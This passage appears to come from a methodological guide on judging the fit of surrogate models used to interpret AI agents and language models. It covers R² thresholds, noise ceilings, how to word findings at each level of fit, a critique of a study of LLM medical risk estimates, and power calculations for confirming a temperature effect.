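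Chemists who predict a molecule's biological activity from its structure use a longer list of conditions for a satisfactory model, which they credit to Golbraikh and Tropsha. *Computational investigation of unsaturated ketone derivatives as MAO-B inhibitors* gives these conditions as a cross-validated R² above 0.5, a test-set R² above 0.6, and a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 for a line through the origin fitted to a plot of observed against predicted activity.

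The thresholds vary between and within papers. The same paper also gives 0.5 as the minimum for test-set R², and *Revealing innovative JAK1 and JAK3 inhibitors* attributes that lower figure to Golbraikh and Tropsha. *QSAR and Pharmacophore Modeling of Nitrogen Heterocycles* applies more than a dozen conditions and rejects any model that falls short of the recommended minimums. *Assisting Multitargeted Ligand Affinity Prediction of Receptor Tyrosine Kinases* describes a later amendment that allows practical use of a model if its error on independent data is low. This is sensible because a chemist who needs predictions within a certain error cares more about that error than about R². All four papers justify their main thresholds by citing earlier work rather than by showing what goes wrong below them.

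The slope condition resembles the earlier check of a curve against held-out scores, but it is much weaker because the line has to pass through the origin. If the activities in a test set average 6.5, a model that predicts 6.5 for every molecule has a slope of exactly 1, even though it has learned nothing. The earlier check avoids this problem by including an intercept.

### What a cut-off can and can't do

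An analyst who sees an attractive curve before its score can nearly always find a reason why a score of 0.4 is good enough. A cut-off chosen in advance removes that temptation, and a reviewer can check it in seconds.

But cut-offs from computer experiments don't transfer directly to noisy targets. Many simulators always give the same output for the same input, so their noise ceiling is 1 and any shortfall is misfit. The noisy agent's ceiling is 0.35, so even a perfect surrogate would fail a cut-off of 0.7. Dividing R² by the ceiling makes the comparison fairer. The forest's R² of 0.30 becomes 0.86 for the noisy agent, which would pass, and 0.38 for the steady agent, which would fail.

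A pass-or-fail cut-off on the whole surrogate also reveals little about a particular curve, because it treats all the curves alike. Suppose a better forest for the steady agent has an R² of 0.60. Its misfit is 20, so when the settings vary independently, a wholly false curve could have a standard deviation of up to 4.5 points. If the step limit's curve has a standard deviation of 6 points, it must be at least partly real, but a temperature curve with a standard deviation of 3 points could still be an artefact.

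It is therefore better to fix the test in advance but apply it to each curve separately. Before looking at the plots, the agent team could decide to describe a curve as a finding only if it is too large to be entirely false, or if the interval for its slope on held-out scores excludes zero. With six curves, the team should use wider intervals to allow for the number of tests. A minimum score for the whole surrogate is still useful for deciding when to show no curves.

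### Wording for each level of fit

The same temperature curve can support quite different sentences. The examples below assume that the team drew its settings at random.

| Fit | What to do with the plot | Suitable wording | Unsuitable wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² at or below zero | Withhold it, or show it as a failed fit | "The forest predicted new scores no better than their mean, so its temperature curve supports no conclusion." | "Temperature makes little difference to the agent." |
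| Low R², large misfit | Treat the shape as a hypothesis | "The forest suggests that scores may rise with temperature, which new runs could test." | "Scores rise until a temperature of 0.7 and then level off." |
| Low R², close to the noise ceiling | Report an average tendency with its uncertainty | "Scores were about 10 points higher on average at a temperature of 1 than at 0 (95% interval 7 to 14), but single runs varied widely." | "A run at a temperature of 1 will score 10 points more than a run at 0." |
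| High R² | Describe the target within the data's range | "Between temperatures of 0 and 1, this agent's average score on this benchmark rises by about 10 points." | "Higher temperatures make AI agents perform better." |

A failed fit is often worth reporting, because readers can't tell how many surrogates researchers tried if only the successful ones are published. But showing the failed surrogate's curve is likely to mislead, because people remember a shape longer than the warning beside it. If researchers do show the curve, they should print the score inside the plot, where it is hard to crop out. The same applies to a score slightly above zero if its interval includes zero.

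If the team doesn't know the ceiling, it should use the wording for a large misfit. Otherwise anyone with a poor surrogate could blame noise without having measured it. A hypothesis is also more useful when it is clear what result would count against it. For example, "Scores at 0.7 should exceed scores at 0.3 by about 4 points" is easier to test than "temperature seems to matter".

The figures in the third row come from the earlier regression of all 400 scores on temperature. A phrase such as "on average" is necessary because many individual runs at temperature 1 will score lower than runs at 0.

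Even with a high score, weak features need the wording from the second row unless they pass their own check. A six-panel figure may therefore need different wording for different panels. Verbs such as "raises" and "improves" also need causal evidence, which the agent team has because it randomized its settings. Hemenway and Wolfe couldn't vary one feature of an essay at a time, and they write of DeBERTa's "apparent scoring priorities", which claims no more than their data support.

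### How a study of medical predictions reports its fit

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, use surrogates to find out what language models have learned about medicine. They invented 20,000 patients by drawing values for 20 risk factors at random. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now superseded, to estimate each patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, ten times per patient. The researchers fitted a linear regression to each model's answers and plotted the coefficients with 95% intervals. Three similar experiments covered kidney function, stroke and lung function.

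The paper says that a surrogate's insights would be irrelevant if it predicted poorly, because they would come from a failed approximation. It tests the cardiovascular surrogates on the health records of 357,113 people in the UK Biobank. The surrogate for GPT-4 had a C-index of 0.736, meaning that in about 74% of comparable pairs of people, it gave the higher risk to the one who had a heart attack or stroke sooner. Two standard clinical formulas did slightly worse.

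This is good evidence that the surrogate predicts disease, but it isn't a test of fidelity to GPT-4.

The figures for fidelity are in the captions of supplementary tables:

| Experiment | R² of the surrogates for the language models' answers |
|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 0.683–0.876 |
| Kidney function | 0.840–0.957 |
| Stroke | 0.801–0.876 |
| Lung function | 0.721–0.979 |

The paper describes no held-out data for these scores. That matters little here, because a linear regression with 21 coefficients and 20,000 patients barely overfits. Reporting the scores as ranges is a bigger problem, because readers can't tell which language model the surrogate that scored 0.683 approximated.

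The straight lines can also be wrong at an R² in this range. With the published coefficients for GPT-4, the surrogate predicts a risk of about −7% for a 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, has none of the listed conditions, and has a blood pressure of 120/80 and ordinary blood results. GPT-4 is very unlikely to have given negative percentages, so the surrogate must fit badly for people at low risk. The C-index can't show this because it depends only on how the surrogate ranks people.

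Some of the findings are still convincing because of the random draws. In the kidney experiment, Han and colleagues varied race independently of age, sex and creatinine, a waste product measured to assess the kidneys. GPT-4's estimates of kidney function were about 15% higher for patients described as Black, and Claude's were about 23% higher. An older clinical equation used a similar adjustment of 16%, which medical researchers have since rejected. Because race was varied at random, these average differences would be valid even if the surrogates had fitted much worse. A suitable sentence is "GPT-4's estimates were about 15% higher on average when the prompt described the patient as Black."

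The smaller effects are less certain. The paper points out that Claude's coefficient for waist–hip ratio was 9.3 times GPT-4's. But a difference of 0.1 in the ratio, which is large for most people, changes the predicted risk by only 0.4 percentage points for Claude and 0.04 for GPT-4. The researchers fitted GPT-4's coefficient to all 200,000 answers and got 0.43, with a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.71. If they treated the ten answers about each patient as independent, the interval is too narrow. The three answers shown in the paper's example prompt for this experiment were all 9.5%. If the ten answers were always identical, the correct interval would be √10 times as wide, from about −0.5 to 1.3. It would then include zero, and the 9.3-fold difference between the models would mean very little.

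The researchers could have improved their reporting without running new prompts, by holding out all the answers for 4,000 patients and giving a separate R² for each language model, with an interval of about ±0.01 for a score of 0.8. They could also have used the repeated answers in the cardiovascular and stroke experiments to calculate the noise ceiling.

Recent papers vary in how they report held-out fit. Hemenway and Wolfe give their held-out R² in the abstract, and the aircraft study reports its error on 700 held-out designs before showing any plots.

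### Confirming the effect with fresh runs

Once the agent team has a specific hypothesis about temperature, it can test that hypothesis without a surrogate. The forest's curve rises about 10 points between 0 and 1, so it predicts a difference of about 4 points between temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7. The team runs the agent at both temperatures and compares the average scores.

The number of runs depends on the size of the difference, the standard deviation of the scores and how often the team is willing to miss a real effect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points, the number at each temperature is

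n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 4² ≈ 98

The total is about 196 runs. For each run, the team draws the other five settings at random, as it did in the original experiment, so the result averages over the same kinds of configuration. It should also mix the runs at the two temperatures in random order, so that an update to the language model can't be mistaken for an effect of temperature.

These have to be new runs. The team has already used the 300 training scores to draw the curve and the 100 held-out scores to check it, so neither set can provide independent confirmation.

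The team can save runs by testing both temperatures under each configuration and comparing the scores within each pair, which removes differences between configurations from the comparison. If temperature has the same effect in every configuration, the noisy agent needs about 64 pairs and the steady agent about 20. If the effect varies, both would need more.

Comparing temperatures of 0 and 1 would take even fewer runs, about 16 at each without pairing, because the predicted difference is 10 points. But this would test only the overall rise, so if the team is deciding whether to move from 0.3 to 0.7, it should test those two values.

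The 4-point prediction may be too high, since surrogates can exaggerate effects. If the true difference is 2 points, 98 runs at each temperature have about a 29% chance of detecting it, and the team would need about 392 at each for 80% power. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* notes that researchers often recommend stricter standards, such as a 1% significance level and 95% power, for simulations, where data are easier to produce. At that significance level and power, detecting a 4-point difference would take about 223 runs at each temperature.

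With 98 runs at each temperature, the 95% interval is the measured difference plus or minus about 2.8 points. If the team measures 3.5 points, it can write: "Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 increased this agent's average score by 3.5 points (95% interval 0.7 to 6.3)." If it measures 0.5 points, the interval runs from −2.3 to 3.3. The team should report that the 4-point rise in the forest's curve was probably too large, and that a smaller effect in either direction is possible.
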